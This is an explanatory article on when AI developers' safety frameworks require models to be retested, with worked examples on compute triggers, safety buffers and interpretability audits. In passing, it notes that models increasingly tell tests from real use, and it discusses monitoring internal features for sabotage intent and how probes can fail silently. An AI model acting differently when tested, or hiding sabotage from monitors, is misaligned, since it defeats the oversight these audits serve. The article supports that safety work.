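# Re-evaluation triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks and their use for interpretability audits

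## What a re-evaluation trigger does, and what an interpretability audit is

A re-evaluation trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires an AI developer to repeat a safety assessment. Triggers appear in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Most frameworks focus on help with biological or chemical weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. This level is called a capability threshold.

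The research organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first one to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve address when or how often testing must happen. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the framework from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so the retesting rule may differ from one model to the next.

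### Why a test result has a date on it

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous domain. For example, an evaluator might give the model access to a mock company network with known weaknesses and count how many machines it breaks into. The developer then compares the result with the capability threshold for cyberattacks.

That result applies to one version of the model, with particular prompts, tools and computing power per answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, argues that a capability claim which omits these details describes only a testing configuration. For example, "the model cannot break into the network" means only that these testers could not get it to do so that month.

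An evaluation result can become outdated in several ways. The developer may keep training the model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the stages after the large initial run, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Someone may also find a better way to use a model whose weights have not changed. METR gives the example of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, which may still have the ability to fulfill them if someone later discovers the right prompt. A developer also cannot wait until release to test the model, because anyone who steals the weights of an unreleased model gets its abilities too.

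A full assessment can include trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Developers can't repeat such trials for every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), so they need an easy-to-apply rule for deciding when a full assessment is due.

### The six parts of a trigger

Take an invented company, Northgate, with this rule in its framework:

> When a model in training passes three times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, Northgate will run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on it. Results are due within thirty days and before any release. The head of safety decides whether a model has passed this threshold.

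Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms, so that models with equal values have roughly equal capability. The rule has six parts, each of which addresses a specific gap.

| Part | In Northgate's rule | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Effective compute | Nobody knows what to measure between tests |
| Threshold | Three times | Any amount of growth can pass as minor |
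| Reference model | The last fully assessed model | Growth has no fixed starting point |
| Action required | The full set of dangerous-capability tests | A quick check can stand in for an assessment |
| Deadline | Thirty days, and before release | The test can come after the harm |
| Person who decides | The head of safety | Doubtful cases stay open |

The choice of reference model determines whether a series of small increases sets off the trigger. Suppose Northgate fully assesses a model in January and sets its effective compute at 1. A model in April reaches 2, which is below the threshold. A model in July reaches 4, and the trigger fires. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, both steps would count only as doublings and the trigger would not fire. After five such doublings, the company would be running a model with 32 times the effective compute of any model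 it had fully assessed.

The deadline matters because training can continue during testing. Developers usually want a test's alarm level to be somewhat below the capability threshold, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. Suppose a model just short of Northgate's alarm level would need four times its effective compute to reach the threshold. The trigger fires at three times the original compute. If effective compute grows by another 20% during the thirty days of testing, it reaches 3.6 times by the time the results arrive, which is still inside the buffer. If it grows by 50%, it reaches 4.5 times, and the model crosses the threshold before testing ends.

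Real frameworks are often looser than Northgate's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve of them, found commitments too vague for an outsider to easily tell whether a company had kept them. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reported that even the newer and fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. If a trigger has either defect, it can fail without anyone being able to show it.

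Even a precise trigger can fail to show whether evidence is out of date. Suppose Northgate spends the spring on reinforcement learning that uses little computing power but makes the January model far better at finding software flaws. If effective compute stays under three times the reference, the trigger doesn't fire, even though the January results are out of date. Or suppose the July model has four times the effective compute but no new abilities. The trigger fires correctly, and the retest changes nothing. Whether a trigger fired according to its terms is therefore a separate question from whether the evidence was out of date.

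### Reading a model's internals

Capability evaluations measure behaviour, which can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before deployment. An interpretability audit assesses a model using evidence from its internal activity or weights as well as its behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says such techniques aim to provide evidence of trustworthiness based on insight into why a system behaves as it does.

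As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Each list is called an activation, written here as a vector *h*, and interpretability audits start from these activations. Nobody can read them directly, so auditors commonly use three kinds of tool.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents a given prompt as a test. The auditor collects activations from prompts that are plainly tests and prompts that are plainly ordinary use, labels them, and fits the formula *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*. Here *h* is the activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and *g* turns the result into a probability. For a new prompt, the probe might return a probability of 0.9 for "test".

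An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. The model may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up on something that merely accompanies the property, such as the formal wording of test questions. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, either. The survey accepts probes for early detection and for generating hypotheses, but lists judging a model's safety on probe results among the inappropriate uses.

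A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties: it is a learned dictionary that breaks activations into features meant to be individually understandable. It approximates each activation as *h ≈ Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries and *z* records how strongly each entry is present. In the standard version, training minimises

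‖*h − Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries at once, so most of *z* ends up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. An auditor might find one that responds to text about explosives, and later see it active while the model answers a question about garden fertiliser. This is a reason to look more closely but not proof of a problem because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a feature with a sensible label may play no part in producing the answer.

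The third kind of tool gives its result in sentences. An interpreter, in the broad sense, is any tool or AI model that turns a model's internal activity into explanations or verdicts, and recent ones are language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a design in which the auditor asks the oracle a question in plain language, with a placeholder in the prompt, and the software adds a rescaled copy of the target model's activation at that position. For example, a shopping assistant with hidden instructions to favour one brand of printer might recommend a printer to a customer without mentioning the instructions. If the auditor feeds the oracle an activation from that conversation and asks what the assistant has been told to do, the oracle might answer "promote a particular brand".

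*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a question about the activation. One model writes a description of the activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training score is based on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains. In the printer case, the description might mention a brand preference that isn't stated in the reply.

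The fluent answers these tools give can make them seem more reliable than they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the developers of one oracle warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that natural language autoencoders make false claims about the text the target model has read. Both kinds of interpreter also depend on the model they read, which matters for any retesting rule. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers build them by fine-tuning copies of that model.

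### From a finding to a safety case

A safety case is a document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects evidence to a decision such as whether to release a model, which nobody can make from a probe score or a list of features alone. *Safety Cases* (2024) took the idea from other industries, six of which already used it in the United Kingdom, and applied it to catastrophic risks from AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

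Roger Grosse's sketch on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog outlines how a developer could use interpretability to argue that a model is not carrying out sabotage. The developer would use a method like a sparse autoencoder to find "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and then monitor them while the model is in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how the developer would find such features, since they must almost never activate in ordinary use, yet automatic methods for labelling features need examples of them activating. Grosse's post acknowledges that none of its sketches fully succeeds, as the forum summary *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* notes.

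For now, interpretability can support a modest claim better than a sweeping one. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to state how much of the model they examined and with what tools. An auditor can defend "we found no sign of deception among the thousand features we checked" but not "the model has no deceptive features."

Even the modest claim holds only for a limited time. Lee and colleagues observe that once engineers have validated the design of an aircraft or a reactor, its safety case stays largely settled until the next design change or certification. AI models keep changing through fine-tuning, and a company that builds on someone else's model may get an update without notice. A safety case for AI therefore needs a validity boundary, which states the model version, use and capability level for which the case holds.

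### Two ways for evidence to go stale

Whether a model has moved outside that boundary depends on the kind of evidence. A capability evaluation is out of date once the model can do more than it could when it was tested, while an interpretability finding is out of date once the model's internals, or the tool used to read them, have changed. Both often happen together, since a large training run is likely to change a model's abilities and its internals, but either can happen without the other.

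Suppose Northgate gives its January model better software for browsing and running code without changing the weights. The cyberattack results may now be badly out of date. The probe still matches the network the auditor fitted it to, although it may be less reliable on the new inputs.

Now suppose Northgate distils the same model, training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate its outputs, and the copy gets the same scores on every dangerous-capability test. A re-evaluation trigger based on capability growth would not fire. But the smaller network has its own activations, perhaps with vectors of a different length, so the old probe may not even run on it. Problems after light fine-tuning are harder to notice, because the vectors keep their length and the probe still returns numbers, even if they no longer mean anything. Barez and colleagues call this kind of failure silent. If Northgate had adopted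 Grosse's sketch and the feature no longer tracked harmful intent, the log would show no warnings, just as it would for a model with no harmful intent.

An audit's verdict can change even if the model does not, for example if Northgate replaces its activation oracle with a newer one that produces different descriptions of the same activations. Effective compute does not reflect this change, because it measures what went into training the model.

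Existing triggers were developed for capability evaluations, and most of the quantities they measure are proxies for growth in capability. Their usefulness for deciding when to repeat an interpretability audit depends on how closely changes in a model's internals follow those quantities, and on whether anyone also monitors the interpreter.

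## Triggers set by compute growth and by the calendar

Numerical triggers are the easiest to write down. A developer can promise to test a model again once it has grown by a certain factor, or after a certain number of months. Between September 2023 and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the South Korean internet company NAVER published such rules. Most of them used both a growth factor and a time interval, because the growth factor mainly tracks the large initial training run, and gains from later fine-tuning and better tools are harder to measure.

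### How developers estimate effective compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in technique. It proposed tracking this with metrics such as a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text.

To turn a loss into an amount of compute, researchers can train several models of increasing size with one fixed recipe, record the loss of each and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is a power law:

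*L = a / C^b*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. The researchers then measure the loss of a new model and read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach it. If the reference model has a loss of *L₀* and the new model has a loss of *L₁*, effective compute has grown by a factor of

*K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/b)*

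Suppose Northgate, the invented company, finds that *b* is 0.05 and that its January model has a loss of 2.00. A new model with a loss of 1.87 would have 3.8 times the January model's effective compute, and one with a loss of 1.86 would have 4.3 times. Under a 4x rule, only the model at 1.86 needs a full assessment, although the two losses differ by about half a percent.

The choice of test set also matters, because a model that has improved mostly at programming will show more growth on code than on novels. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

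Google DeepMind defined the quantity differently for its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024. It used scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number, and estimated that a 6x increase in this number corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with splitting extra compute evenly between a larger model and more data, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

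NAVER (2024) set its threshold at a sixfold increase in "performance" and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator. The threshold makes little sense for scores on an ordinary test, because a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly can't score six times higher. The rule is usable only if "performance" means something like effective compute.

None of these measures would register a change in a model's internals that left its performance alone, which is a limitation for interpretability audits.

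### The numbers in the first frameworks

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would evaluate its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also evaluate them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need more frequent testing, for example after every 2x increase.

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute grew by more than 2x or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework set no calendar interval for these evaluations, but it required the responsible team to send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board.

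Google DeepMind's thresholds were a 6x increase in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress, but its commitment was softer because it wrote that it was "aiming" to evaluate at those points. NAVER planned to assess its most capable systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It applied this schedule only to the risk of losing control of an AI system. For misuse, it used a separate risk matrix without a timetable.

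Anthropic changed its calendar threshold in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and kept the new one through version 2.2. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had grown 4x, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example through better prompts or software that lets it use tools. Anthropic measured these gains in calendar time because it had no more precise metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

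Microsoft also checks models covered by its framework at least every six months, according to the excerpts collected by METR, but with a lighter test. It checks the models against leading indicators to track progress in fine-tuning and tools, and only those that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment.

### The safety buffer

Anthropic designed its 2023 evaluations to give a warning before a model reached the capability threshold. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x compute, deliberately larger than the 4x interval between tests.

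Suppose the alarm level is at an effective compute of 1 and the capability threshold is at 6. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alarm level and passes. The next test is due when effective compute has grown 4x, so the model is then just under 4. The alarm sounds, and the model can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. In general, the scheme works if

*test interval × growth during testing ≤ safety buffer*

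Anthropic's numbers allow a model's effective compute to grow by up to 1.5x during testing. At a steady growth rate of 9x a year, this takes about 2.2 months. Google DeepMind left less room, because it wanted a model to set off its tests before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. Its interval between evaluations was also 6x in effective compute, so a buffer of exactly 6x would leave no time for testing.

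Effective compute can grow much faster within a single training run than the yearly average. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and ends at ten times the effective compute of the reference model, which scored just under the alarm level. If effective compute rises evenly, the 4x trigger fires on day 40 and the model reaches the threshold on day 60, so the testers have 20 days instead of two months. If they take a month, the model is at 7x when the results arrive. The developer could avoid this by pausing the run on day 40, but Anthropic had chosen the larger buffer so that training could continue during the tests.

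A warning that comes too late or too early can have serious consequences. Under the 2023 policy, if a model passed the next threshold during training, staff would lock down access to its weights and executives would consider deleting them. If the warning came far too early and stronger safeguards weren't ready, training would stop until staff had confirmed that the model was safe, built new tests and updated the policy.

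For the 6x buffer to be useful, dangerous abilities, such as designing a weapon, must also improve predictably with effective compute. If a model goes from useless to competent within one doubling of effective compute, tests at 1x and 4x may give no warning, and the model may still be dangerous at 6x.

### How often each trigger would fire

At a steady growth rate of *g* per year, a trigger set at a factor of *k* fires every

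*12 × ln k / ln g* months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example of growth in effective compute that is illustrative and not a measurement of Anthropic's own progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows 9x. If two years' worth of that progress happens in one year, effective compute grows about 81x.

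| Trigger | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | Fires every 3.8 months | Fires every 1.9 months |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023 to 2025) | Fires every 7.6 months | Fires every 3.8 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind and NAVER, 2024) | Fires every 9.8 months | Fires every 4.9 months |
| Every 3 months | 1.7x growth between tests | 3x growth between tests |
| Every 6 months | 3x growth between tests | 9x growth between tests |

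When progress doubles in speed, the compute triggers fire twice as often. The calendar triggers stay where they are and let more growth through.

The table also shows that the compute clauses in the early frameworks would rarely have mattered under steady growth. At 9x a year, Anthropic's three-month test would always come well before its 4x test. The compute clause would come first only if effective compute grew by more than 4x every three months, or 256x a year. For the 6x clauses of Google DeepMind and NAVER, the figure is 1,296x a year. The clauses were mainly protection against sudden jumps, such as the 100-day run above.

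Anthropic's move to a six-month interval made its compute clause more important, because the clause would now trigger testing first whenever compute grew more than 16x a year. At 81x a year, it would trigger after 3.8 months. If testing took another month, compute would have grown 5.8x by the time the results arrived, just within a 6x buffer. With the calendar clause alone, it would have grown 9x before testing began.

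### Why the reference model must stay fixed

A series of small updates can use up the whole safety buffer if each is compared with the previous update instead of the last fully assessed model. Suppose Northgate fully assesses a model just under the alarm level and then releases five updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The updates have 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so a 4x trigger measured from that model fires at the fourth update. If Northgate instead compares each update with the previous one, the trigger never fires, even though the fifth update exceeds a 6x buffer.

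Anthropic's 2023 text required a test after every 4x "jump" but didn't state the starting point. From version 2.0 on, the starting point was the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so a quick preliminary check that finds little growth doesn't reset it.

When the measuring method changes, the fixed reference also has to be measured again. If Northgate switches to a new test set in the spring, for example, it needs to measure the January model on that set too. Otherwise the growth factor would be calculated from measurements on two different scales, and the trigger could fire early or late without anyone noticing. This could have come up in practice, since Anthropic reserved the right to replace effective compute with another metric.

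### What Anthropic's 2024 review found

When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had kept to the first version. The results, on a page of policy updates maintained by Anthropic (2026), are a rare account of how numeric triggers worked inside a company. Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
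- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.
- In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer, and relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

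Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the late evaluations, because effective compute growing at 9x a year increases by about 2% in three days. The delay also gave the teams time to improve their elicitation.

The missing techniques and the missing buffer are more serious, because they affect what the tests could show. Suppose chain-of-thought prompting helps a model as much as a doubling of effective compute would. If testers leave it out, the warning comes at twice the effective compute it should, and a 6x buffer shrinks to 3x. This is less than the 4x interval between tests, so a model could pass one test and be over the threshold by the next, even though the trigger fired on schedule both times. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It argued that it did not yet need precise buffer predictions because capabilities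 were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. In the changelog of version 3.4, Anthropic explains that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. To meet a deadline that is easy to check, teams may neglect work whose quality is harder to check. The review supports this explanation, since the evaluations were both slightly late and incomplete.

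Version 2.0 also dropped the 6x buffer. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. It would instead make informal forecasts of how much elicitation might improve and how a model would perform when the next round of tests began. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than 4x for a model just below a threshold. Dropping the buffer was more honest than keeping a number Anthropic couldn't support, but the buffer had justified the 4x interval, and nobody can check whether 4x is short enough without knowing how large the buffer is. Some critics had expected the policy to become more specific as the methods matured, and complained that it had become less specific.

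The wording of the new timing rule was also disputed. Anthropic wrote that it would "routinely" test its models with a preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one if a model had reached the 4x or six-month threshold. Critics objected that "routinely" set no schedule for the preliminary assessment, so the policy didn't clearly commit the company to a comprehensive assessment every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it did. Others accepted that this was the intention, but pointed out that the rule specified when an assessment should start, not when it should finish.

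The critics' objection is right as a reading of the text, but it matters more for the compute condition than for the calendar one. Anyone can tell when six months have passed, but effective compute is unknown until someone measures it, so a 4x trigger depends on how often "routinely" means in practice. The finishing date was also loose, because Anthropic wrote that testing and the decision that followed should "ideally" take about a month. Two sets of results could therefore be seven months apart, and effective compute growing at 9x a year would increase 3.6x in that time.

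### From compute multiples to Risk Reports

Most of these numbers have since disappeared. By December 2025, the timing rules that METR quotes from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's newer frameworks contained neither a compute multiple nor a fixed interval. They depended instead on judging whether a model had changed significantly.

NAVER dropped its quarterly and sixfold conditions in July 2026. NAVER (2026) explains that its services now combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can pose different risks in different services. It therefore bases its safety measures on the service and continues evaluations after launch, but at no fixed interval. This suits a company whose products depend on how it combines models, but growth in any one model no longer triggers a test by itself.

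Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and its timing rules contain no compute clause. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

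Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not with each new model. Releases come with system cards, which describe a model and the tests run on it, and Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it judges a newly released model to be significantly more capable. In version 2.2, a trigger required a comprehensive assessment of a particular model, whereas the Risk Report schedule requires a publication about all of the models together. The report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the schedule doesn't determine when Anthropic must run those evaluations.

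Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite, which had little to do with timing, was that the overall risk from AI depends on every developer. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

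These arguments are about what should follow from a test result and don't explain why a developer should stop using compute growth to decide when to test. The changelog gives no separate reason for dropping the 4x clause, but it does give one for the reporting schedule. Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain applicable for several months. To make this easier, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2024, when it also chose fewer assessments in the hope of better ones.

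Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They value the Risk Reports because these cover internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while independent review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

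Outsiders can check the new schedule more easily than the old one. They can see whether six months have passed since the last Risk Report, but they could not tell whether a model had reached 4x, because that calculation depends on Anthropic's private loss curves and datasets.

The drawback is that the schedule doesn't respond to the speed of progress. A report can appear 30 days after the date it covers, and the next can follow six months later, so a model released just after that date may have to wait about seven months for a report that covers it. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 3.6x in that time. If the pace of progress doubles, to 81x a year, it grows 13x. Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research partly by such a doubling. In such a period, the system cards and the separate analyses of more capable models would have to provide the assessments between reports.

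Model capabilities also now appear to change substantially within six months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At this pace, it rises about 3.2-fold in six months, for example from one day of work to more than three. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, it would rise only 1.8-fold.

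A model's time horizon can grow without the model reaching a capability threshold, and software tasks reveal little about biological weapons. But unlike effective compute measured during pretraining, time horizons include gains from post-training, which the calendar clauses were meant to cover. A developer would have to assess its models every 3.6 months to limit the increase between assessments to a doubling. This is close to the three-month interval that Anthropic gave up in 2024 because it left too little time for good tests.

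## Triggers that rest on a judgement that the model has changed

Under the rules that replaced most of the growth factors, a developer repeats its assessment when its own staff judge that a model has changed enough to matter. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published such rules, which differ in what counts as a change and in what the developer must do once it finds one.

### Three versions of "changed enough"

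In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind committed to a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model. Later versions of the same model needed another assessment only if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company reasoned that such a change could undermine its earlier argument that the model's risks were acceptable.

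Version 3.1, from April 2026, turned this reasoning into a second condition. Google DeepMind now reassesses an updated model only if the model has gained materially in capability and the company believes the gain could undermine the earlier argument. Suppose Northgate, the invented company, releases an update that is much better at translating Finnish. Under version 3.0, the update would need a full assessment. Under version 3.1, Northgate could skip the assessment, because translating Finnish better does little to help anyone build a weapon. The second condition avoids unnecessary work, but staff now have to judge whether a gain is dangerous before they run the tests meant to determine that.

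Both versions are triggered only by gains in capability, so neither would require a new assessment if an update broke a probe that Northgate's safety case relied on but did not make the model more capable.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists the deployments it covers. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, these include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any system acting on its own that substantially advances "the capability frontier", even if only employees use it. The framework also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. To recognise such a gain, someone must have predicted its size and then measured it, so this item works only if OpenAI also tests its small updates.

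Anthropic's clause covers models that appear between two of its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, still current in December 2026, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models used only inside the company, the standard is risk instead of capability, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed.

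An earlier public analysis can be part of a system card, so the baseline for comparison changes with every release that has one. A series of small improvements may therefore never require a separate analysis. A compute rule that compares each model with its predecessor has the same weakness. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing each update with the last version that had a full assessment.

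### Why developers moved to judgement

The fixed numbers had led to rushed tests and relied on proxies that missed much of the improvement after the initial training run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A compute rule might never trigger a re-evaluation of a model improved without such a run.

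Anthropic had also found it hard to specify tests in advance. In 2024, it replaced its prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Judgement can also lead a developer to do more than its rules require. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The promise was sensible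 because it is much easier to tell whether a model is clearly better than its predecessor than whether it can automate research.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less comfortable with discretion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects developers to act on an obvious risk even if no threshold has technically been crossed. He also expects them to reword or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He objects to this because an if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before the pressure of a release gives everyone a reason to find exceptions.

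Anthropic revised the definition of its automated-research threshold in April and again in July 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In July, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Rewording a threshold as models approach it looks bad, but Anthropic still determined four months later, under the new wording, that it had met the threshold.

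### A cheap test before the expensive one

Judging every update closely would take too long, so developers screen updates first. Google DeepMind describes the procedure in most detail:

1. When a post-training run ends, staff compare various checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. They consider each model's origin, size and types of input, as well as its scores on general benchmarks.
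2. If they find a material gain, they may run lighter versions of the company's dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the capability thresholds.
3. If the gain could undermine the earlier argument for accepting the model's risks, the model gets a full assessment, with suitable tools and computing power to bring out its best performance.

OpenAI also uses a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with frequent updates. Experts carry out more resource-intensive "deep dives" to make sure that the automated evaluations measure the right things.

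Screening checkpoints first can save a lot of time. Suppose Northgate produces 20 checkpoints a year, and a screening test takes a day while a full assessment takes a month. Fully assessing every checkpoint would take 20 months of work. If the screen flags four, Northgate needs 20 days of screening and four months of full assessments.

However, a full assessment can only catch dangerous models that reach it. If the screen flags 80% of dangerous updates and the full assessment recognises 90% of those, the whole procedure catches

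*0.8 × 0.9 = 72%*

If the screen flags only 20%, the procedure catches 18%, and even a perfect full assessment would raise this to just 20%.

General benchmarks are particularly poor at detecting narrow gains. Reinforcement learning on software flaws could make a model much better at cyberattacks while hardly changing its average score across reasoning, coding and languages. Google DeepMind's lighter danger tests could catch this, but the company says only that it "may" run them, and it does so after a material gain has shown up.

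Google DeepMind may also update a test's alarm level if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold and that the risks are acceptable. If rapid progress has made the safety buffer too small, it may adjust the level or test more often. Both responses make sense when a test was badly calibrated, but an outsider who sees only the new level can't tell whether the company was correcting the test or using calibration as a convenient excuse.

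### When screening tests saturate

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one. Suppose Northgate's screen has 200 tasks, and an update needs a full assessment if it solves at least ten percentage points more of them than the reference model. This works if the reference model solves 60%. If it solves 97%, the largest possible gain is three points, so the trigger can't fire for any model, however dangerous. In general, a trigger that requires a gain of *d* over a reference score of *s* can fire only if

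*s + d ≤ 100%*

Lowering the required gain to two points wouldn't help much, because two points are only four tasks. If each result is independent, chance alone gives the difference between two models' scores a standard error of

*√(2 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 200) ≈ 1.7 percentage points*

A two-point gain could easily be due to chance. Northgate could write harder tasks, but it would have to run the reference model on them too, and tasks that take a skilled person days no longer make a quick screening test.

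Anthropic has described this problem three times in 2026. In February, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reached the automated-research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, came out in April. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the safety tests in its system card, the model exceeded the best human performance on every automated-research task. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't replace the company's research staff, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic attributed the unusually large gains to human research rather than AI assistance.

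The summary also shows that results on a single test can be erratic. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, the best result was 252x for Opus 4.5, 190x for Opus 4.6 and 399x for Mythos Preview. Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, but a screen based on this task alone would have shown a decline.

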